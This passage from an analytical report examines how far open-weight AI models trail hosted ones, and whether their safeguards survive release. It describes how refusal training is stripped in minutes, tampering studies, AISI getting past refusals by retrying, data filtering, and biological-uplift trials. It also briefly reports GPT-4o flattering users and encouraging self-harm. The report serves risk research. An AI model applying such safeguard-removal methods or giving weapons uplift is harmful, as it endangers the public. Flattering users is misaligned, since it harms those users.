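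None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns that its cyber results do not carry over to other abilities. The AISI figure for July and Barry's for October also come from different tests, so they don't show that open models fell further behind between those months.

### Why 8 points is more than four months

Epoch's two figures for 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, seem inconsistent. Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

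Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats near-ties. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older hosted model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. So a model that is probably worse can still count as caught up if the difference isn't statistically significant. Under a similar rule in the 2025 analysis, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126.

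The 8-point gap has no such allowance, since Epoch subtracts one score from the other. Four months of average progress is worth about 5 points, so the allowance accounts for roughly the other 3. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, or about 7 points. The remaining 1-point difference is within the error, because the interval around the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, or roughly 5.6 to 9.4 months of average progress. The frontier also moves in jumps, so average progress is only a rough guide over a few months.

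Six months is the better figure for the argument about dangerous knowledge, because an attacker needs a model that can do the job, and "not provably worse" is a lenient test of that. A cautious planner might still assume four months, since the open-weight model could be as good by then.

### Errors in both directions

Epoch can include only models with enough public test results, and companies do not always release their best models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but CAISI tested it. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Leaving out Mythos Preview shrinks GLM-5.2's gap to the top model from 36 points to 19.

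Companies have their models for some time before releasing them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Counting from the end of training would make open models' lag behind GPT-4 about seven months longer. That time can count toward the preparation window, since a company can start warning defenders as soon as it knows what its model can do.

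Developers can also aim their training at public tests, and CAISI's results show that scores on those tests can be misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because the public test is too easy to separate strong models, or because PortBench tests a different skill. But Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it clearly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

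Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who builds open models himself, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that the Artificial Analysis index is probably unrepresentative of the true frontier, and that open models are not really closer to it than ever. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Artificial Analysis later rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of it.

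Other errors make open models look worse than they are. A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time it gets, and testers may not find the best combination. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. To keep private test questions from developers, evaluators often use outside companies to run open-weight models, and some of those companies run the models badly. This could explain part of the difference between private and public tests.

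The computing budget can matter more than the lag between open and closed models. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's rate of progress, that improvement would take about ten months, which is longer than the lag. A patient attacker with an older model might therefore get further than a tester with a newer model and a small token budget. However, more tokens don't always help. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

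The errors that make open models look better than they are are probably larger than those that make them look worse, at least for unfamiliar work. In cyber security, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in the skills that tests cover, but the lag might be longer for a real operation against a well-defended network.

### A constant lag is not a constant gap

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the best hosted model is ahead of the best open-weight one by a factor of

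2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open models lag by four months, hosted models are twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and about 1.5 times as capable if it doubles every seven. Lyptus found that the time horizon for hacking doubles every 5.7 months and estimated that open models lag by the same amount, so hosted models could handle tasks about twice as long as open models could.

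When progress speeds up, open developers have to shorten their lag to keep the same relative distance. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, they would have to cut a four-month lag to 2.3 months to stay within a factor of 1.5.

Even if the ratio between the task lengths that hosted and open-weight models can handle stays constant, the difference in hours grows. Suppose hosted models can do two-hour tasks and open-weight models can do one-hour tasks. If both lengths double every four months, then after a year hosted models can do 16-hour tasks and open-weight models can do eight-hour tasks. The difference has grown from one hour to eight, but an attacker who needed a model that could do a six-hour task can now use an open-weight one.

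If a dangerous task requires a fixed level of ability, a growing gap in ability between closed and open models is therefore little reassurance, because how long open models take to follow closed ones to that level depends only on the time lag. The gap matters more where attackers and defenders compete directly.

### What keeps the lag short

Developers who follow need less computation to reach a given level of capability as methods, data and use of hardware improve. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and gives it a score of 126. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with a little over a quarter of that computation, and it scores 148.

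Cheaper training alone would not keep open models so close, because the leading developers benefit from it too and can spend their larger budgets on improving their models further. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about one-eleventh of the computation. Epoch marks its estimate of GPT-5's computation as speculative, but such a large reduction in so little time suggests that Moonshot benefited from more than ordinary progress in efficiency.

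Some of that help comes from knowing what works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new approach, and others then work out what it did and copy it. OpenAI's o1-preview showed in September 2024 that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answers. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Followers don't have to find out which of many ideas is worth funding, because the first company has already shown that one works. They can also use published research and each other's open weights, and some train their models on a hosted model's answers, a method called distillation.

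Developers can also improve a model without building a new one. A base model first learns from an enormous amount of text. It then learns to reason, follow instructions and use tools in a second stage called post-training. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Zhipu reused the base model, so it did not have to repeat the first stage. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had compared GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks with that of Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had announced five months earlier.

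Post-training makes the lag harder to predict. Somebody may find a way to improve a base model after its weights are already public, and the improvement then takes much less computing power than training a new model. In principle, anyone with enough skill and money could make it, not only the original developer.

Chip supply, however, makes it harder for open models to catch up. Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, and they have fewer of the most advanced chips than American companies and more trouble getting them. ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translation from the satirical Chinese blog FuneralAI, sets out the pessimist's case that Chinese models can't catch up for this reason. It accepts the logic of that case but argues that open release changes the contest, because it puts every AI team outside the closed companies on the same side.

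### Whether the lag will shrink, grow or stop mattering

Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest case for a shrinking lag. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading hosted model of each. The third era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Era | Hosted model to match | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
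|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About twice as long as in the next era |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, updated version, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

AISI's estimates of the lag also fell between 2025 and 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag on the Artificial Analysis index of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, with a low of 2.2 months in between.

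But three eras give only three data points, and the researchers chose the models and tests for each. Their figures also include a less favorable comparison for the third era, in which GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's older figures, in which the gap fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to about zero in February 2025 and then rose to 3.3.

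Extending these trends forward is risky. Mozilla calculated that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of hosted models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would overtake hosted ones about eleven months after Mozilla's September report. That seems unlikely, because open models advance quickly partly by following hosted ones. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* gave 3 December 2026 as the date a frontier open model would appear. On that date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

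There is also a decent case that the lag is growing. Each new approach puts hosted models ahead again, and nobody knows in advance how hard the next one will be to copy. The table gives lags only for levels that open models have already reached, so a sudden slowdown in their progress would take months to show up. AISI notes that its July estimate covers progress up to February 2026 and does not predict how soon open models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

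Slower releases by American companies could make the lag look shorter or longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some of these companies were slowing down over security risks while Chinese developers were not. If the American companies slow their research, open models have time to catch up. If they only keep new models private, their best models continue to improve while the best public ones do not, and competitors have fewer of the new models' answers to learn from.

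Open releases near the frontier could also end, since some developers have become less willing to release the weights of their best models. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the best hosted models in 2024, but its Muse Spark of April 2026 was available only as a hosted model. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* points out that Alibaba, which has released many open-weight Qwen models, did not release the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max. Companies have more reason to withhold weights as their models become worth selling. Zhipu at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but later released the weights.

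If one company stopped releasing open models, the distance would change little. In April 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was less than 2 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index, which is about six weeks of average progress. Open models would therefore have been nearly as strong without Moonshot. For the distance to grow much, several companies would have to stop at about the same time. Some have strong reasons to continue, since free models win users and allies for a company that can't match its rivals' computing power. When the American government considered restrictions after the release of Kimi K3, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models. Zhipu's co-founder Jie Tang says that frontier abilities should be open to everyone as far as possible.

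If open-weight releases stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month. Restrictions on hosted models could then contain new abilities for much longer, but they wouldn't contain the abilities that already downloaded models would still have.

### Who can run the largest models

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly fifty times the memory of a top gaming card. Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, ask for at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, and more for heavy use. Mozilla describes such models as open, but says most people who have them can't run them.

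Smaller open models are further behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Even a single chip can be expensive. Inkling-Small, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on one Nvidia B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. So a person running everything at home waits longer than the usual four to seven months, though perhaps not by much.

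Users don't have to own the hardware, however. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers, and anyone who can pay for such servers and set them up can do the same, without a model provider reading their requests. Many companies also run open-weight models for customers and charge by the token. This is the easiest way to use a large model, but requests then go through a host again.

Open-weight models can cost much less per token. At the developers' list prices, AISI calculated that one attempt on its simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

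The first people to benefit from a new open-weight model are therefore those who can rent and operate a cluster of powerful chips. A lone amateur can use the same model almost as soon through someone else's service, but has to trust the provider not to report how they use it.

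## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

Premise 3, that people who download a model can remove its safeguards, is the best supported of the four. Filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and a newspaper needed less than ten minutes to undo one model's refusal training. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but they have shown this mainly for small models and for facts about biology.

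### What a download leaves behind

A private copy of a model runs without the host's filters, monitoring or bans, and the developer can't correct a mistake in it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Users were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall the copies.

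People also modify open-weight models and pass them on, often across borders. Any of these people can add something harmful, and the more people have handled a model, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what it does.

Refusal training comes with the weights, but AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models' hacking ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

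### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training happens during post-training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. It teaches the model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls such later training a "wrapper" around abilities that have hardly changed. Removing the refusals takes so little work because it doesn't require teaching the model any biology or programming.

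Companies often train an open-weight model further on their own documents, and several research groups have found that this can unintentionally weaken its refusals, even when the documents are harmless.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist changes to a model's weights. They often measure resistance in training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights after the model sees a batch of examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that inventors of these safeguards often report resistance to thousands of steps, but other researchers undo even the best of them within several hundred.

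Hossain and colleagues, from several universities and the safety organisation FAR.AI, then ran their own tests on 21 open-weight models. They tampered with each model in nine ways and searched for the most effective settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly each one complied. To make sure the altered models were still useful, they counted only versions that lost at most 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 on the harmful requests.

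The 10% limit matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When the researchers dropped the limit and tampered only to get harmful answers, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will comply with any request, but its answers are not much help. With the limit in place, attackers lose very little of the model's ability, whereas the attacks on Anthropic's filters made Claude much worse at science.

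Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering. The most resistant of these lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the same model without the defence. The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood a full-strength attack without a large loss of ability.

Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In early runs, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so larger size has offered no protection so far. The scores do not measure whether a harmful answer would work in practice, because the grader judged only how complete and convincing the answer was.

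### How cheap and common removal has become

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. The newspaper's report, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, says this took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The program's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the weakness a known challenge for all open models.

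WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altering a model once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab but now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop.

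These figures are good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, but they are a poor measure of the resulting harm. The program's author counted the 13 million downloads, and one person can account for many of them. A $400 laptop can run only small models, which are further behind the frontier than the largest open-weight models. Llama 3.3 was well over a year old when the Financial Times altered it.

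Some people have good reasons to want models that never refuse. Security researchers use them, and police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. NPR found only anecdotes of dangerous use, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had researched explosives with such a model. Evidence of harm is much clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

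How easily an altered model can be shared matters more than how quickly it can be altered. Once one person has posted an altered model online, others can use it without knowing how to alter one themselves. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to publish the result. If somebody publishes a way around a hosted model's filter, the company can at least fix the filter.

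### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

If later training can't reliably hide a model's dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering the training data, in four steps.

1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons and listed their key terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed and needed no further check.
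3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the rest. Its job was to separate documents on the unwanted subjects from those that merely shared some vocabulary, as an article on hospital hygiene might.
4. The researchers dropped the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search caught, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

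They then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading.

The filtered models also resisted retraining. The researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, and the models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

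But the 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost something like $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can manage thousands. They expect the bigger obstacle to be finding the right text to train on. The datasets and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make and cover fairly harmless subjects. A dangerous collection would also need experts to put it together.

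A safeguard that is expensive to remove by retraining would stop most amateurs, though probably not a government weapons programme. It would no longer stop anyone if a single group removed it and published the retrained model.

### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use whatever text the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A second safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

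The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper can read it, so the model adds little. This is fair for a question with a one-line answer but less convincing for a long project, in which a model might find, compare and apply dozens of papers. Human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large ones.

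The experiment also tested recall of facts, the least worrying kind of dangerous knowledge. The models were too weak for a serious test of practical know-how. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard multiple-choice questions correctly, and always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that test. The researchers removed the questions that were easy to guess, which improved the test, but the models were still weak.

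OpenAI got a less encouraging result with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the cut. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

Filtering looks least promising for cyber security. A programmer has to understand how a flaw could be exploited to repair it, so a model that had never seen texts about security flaws would probably write worse and less secure code. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Much of a model's skill at hacking may not come from texts about hacking anyway. Zhipu improved GLM-5.3 without repeating the first stage of training, the stage these filters work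 on.

Some people also worry that a filtered model would be naive. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that it might not recognize malicious use. Research on toxic language offers some support, since models that had seen less of it were sometimes harder to train to behave well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on what the filter removes. A model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere because it takes no special knowledge, while precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

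Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested both this worry and a finer filter, which hid individual words and phrases instead of dropping whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of the page. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the most finely filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it did not become noticeably more reluctant to answer other questions.

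Their main finding was that filtering worked better the larger the model was, across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was less effective, reducing performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The finer filter also slightly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

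This trend is encouraging, but these results don't show whether it holds at a larger scale. The biggest of these models is about a quarter the size of O'Brien's, and the leading open-weight models are far bigger than either. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. By 2025, several leading companies had said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

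### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can still find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Most developers test how often the released version refuses, which is of little use once people can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this danger by training the larger version of gpt-oss to be harmful before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025.

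OpenAI's staff played an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used the company's own best training methods. They first cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, which left its general ability intact. Then they trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

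OpenAI compared the results with those of its hosted model o3, which it had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse for the biology tests.

| Test | gpt-oss trained for harm, against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on the rest | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
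| Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking challenges | Behind | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every one without hints | Not compared |

The training made a clear difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it learned to use the browser better. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and its failures mostly came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time or giving up on a good approach too early.

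OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either subject. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

OpenAI probably underestimated what an attacker could get from other open-weight models, because it did not give them the same harmful training as gpt-oss. If anything, the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. The test could also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, and an attacker could add back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also wait for better training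 methods, since the weights will still be available. The test therefore gives a good idea of what a skilled attacker could have done in August 2025, but a less reliable one of what the same weights might allow years later.

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to that of the models already available. Even with a perfect test, judging each release by its marginal risk would be a problem because small increases can add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on a hypothetical test, and the best open-weight model scores 50. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release changes very little, but the fifth model reaches 60.

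Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss by also checking the model against the fixed High level. That check gets harder to pass as models improve. A month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology.

### The least careful developer

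Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight developer that had reported a test in which it trained its own model to do harm before release. They point out that without such tests, a developer can look responsible by adding safeguards that anyone can remove. Zhipu took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 by delaying the release of its weights, but a delay doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are out.

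Outsiders can check an open-weight developer's claims about its safeguards by downloading the model and trying to retrain it. If the safeguards fail, though, they find out after the model has spread.

Even if filtering worked on the largest models and most open-weight developers adopted it, an attacker would download a model from a developer that hadn't. If Zhipu was as close behind Moonshot in biology as it was overall in April 2026, careful filtering by Moonshot alone would have delayed an attacker by about six weeks.

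Developers also have little incentive to filter. A developer that does so probably ends up with a model somewhat worse at legitimate biology, while the safety benefit goes to everyone and disappears if a competitor doesn't filter too. An agreement to filter would have to include every company that can train a model near the frontier and is willing to release its weights. There are few such companies, but any that caught up later would also have to join.

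## How much a trailing open model helps with biological weapons

Premise 4 is that a model at the dangerous level gives serious uplift to people who can obtain and run it. A mistake about this would do the most harm in biology, where the evidence is mixed. Models now outscore most specialists on written tests. But in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with models completed the work about as rarely as novices with only the internet. That trial used hosted models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since surpassed them in general capability.

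### The choice of baseline

An open-weight model's marginal risk depends on what one counts as already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) measures it against hosted models or older technology, such as web search. Most of the earlier misuse studies it reviews, including those on biosecurity, did not clearly measure marginal risk. Alarming answers from a model are not evidence of marginal risk until someone has tried to get the same answers from a search engine.

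The paper proposes six steps for assessing the risk better, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An assessor specifies the threat, then works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor then gathers evidence of how much risk releasing the weights would add and how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions.

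The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | What a new open-weight model adds |
|---|---|
| Books and search engines | Possibly a lot, especially for someone who doesn't know what to look up |
| A willing human expert | Probably little, but few attackers have one |
| A hosted model of equal ability | A lot if the hosted model's safeguards hold, little if people can easily get past them |
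| Open-weight models already released | Usually little |

Developers of open-weight models have an obvious reason to prefer the last row. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, rates its model's knowledge of chemistry as comparable to that of other open-weight models and finds no gain in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harm. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker could use one of the other models instead, but it does not account for small increases that add up over many releases.

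*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that developers should not release a model that poses a significant threat, for example by materially helping someone develop biological weapons, if the danger outweighs the benefits. It adds that such a release may become acceptable later, once society has better defences.

The right baseline for the argument about delay is what an attacker could use if the new weights stayed private. That includes search engines, older open-weight models and any help an attacker can still get from hosted models despite their safeguards.

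A dispute in April 2026 was also about the baseline. Biosecurity experts who test models for AI companies told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed help with planning a biological attack. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, had a different complaint, that one model "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

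Both sides could be right, because every fact in an answer may be in a library, but a search engine only helps people who know what to search for. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio likewise contrasts a model that puts all the information together with a search for the pieces, which would probably fail. The companies' reply is therefore reasonable about facts but weak about know-how. Experiments are needed to measure how much that know-how helps someone in a laboratory.

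### What written tests find

The best-known test of practical know-how in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why an experiment went wrong and what to try next. About three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

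Models also help novices on written tests. Scale AI's research division, Scale Labs, worked with SecureBio and two universities to compare novices using models with novices using only internet search. Those with models consistently did better, and on several tests they beat trained experts. Refusals did not seem to hinder them much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites a trial of this kind in which people with a model were about four times as accurate as those without.

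However, novices with models scored only 28% on the virology test, which is above the experts' average but about half of what the latest models score alone. The comparison is rough because the novices may have had weaker models, but it suggests that untrained users can fail to use a good deal of a model's ability.

AISI's results are similar. Models helped its participants write feasible laboratory plans, and by December 2025 AISI was reporting that major models could reliably write protocols for dangerous work. "Feasible" means that experts think a plan could work if someone competent carried it out, and the participants lacked that competence.

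### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether novices could do the laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' filters were off, so the trial is a fair guide to the help someone would get from an open-weight model of the same ability.

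Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core. The organisers stated the goals and provided a fully equipped laboratory, but gave no instructions beyond safety training. Participants had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

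Only four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This result makes an enormous effect unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. When they planned it, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. Because so few participants in either group did, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

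The model group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 steps, 21 of the steps were reached by a larger share of the model group than of the group without models.

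Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than the main analysis, which they had planned in advance.

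Small gains on each task could in principle multiply into a large one, but the trial showed no sign of this. If a novice's chance of success rose by a factor of 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, the novice would be 2.7 times as likely to finish all three. For the core sequence, the researchers estimated a factor of only 1.3, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.4.

### Why the tests and the trial disagree

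One explanation is that the models were often wrong and novices couldn't tell. SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In one core task, participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to choose the right ones.

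A score of 60% is impressive on a test where experts average 22%, but it still means that four answers in ten are wrong. Suppose a project requires ten correct answers and the user can't recognise a wrong one. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

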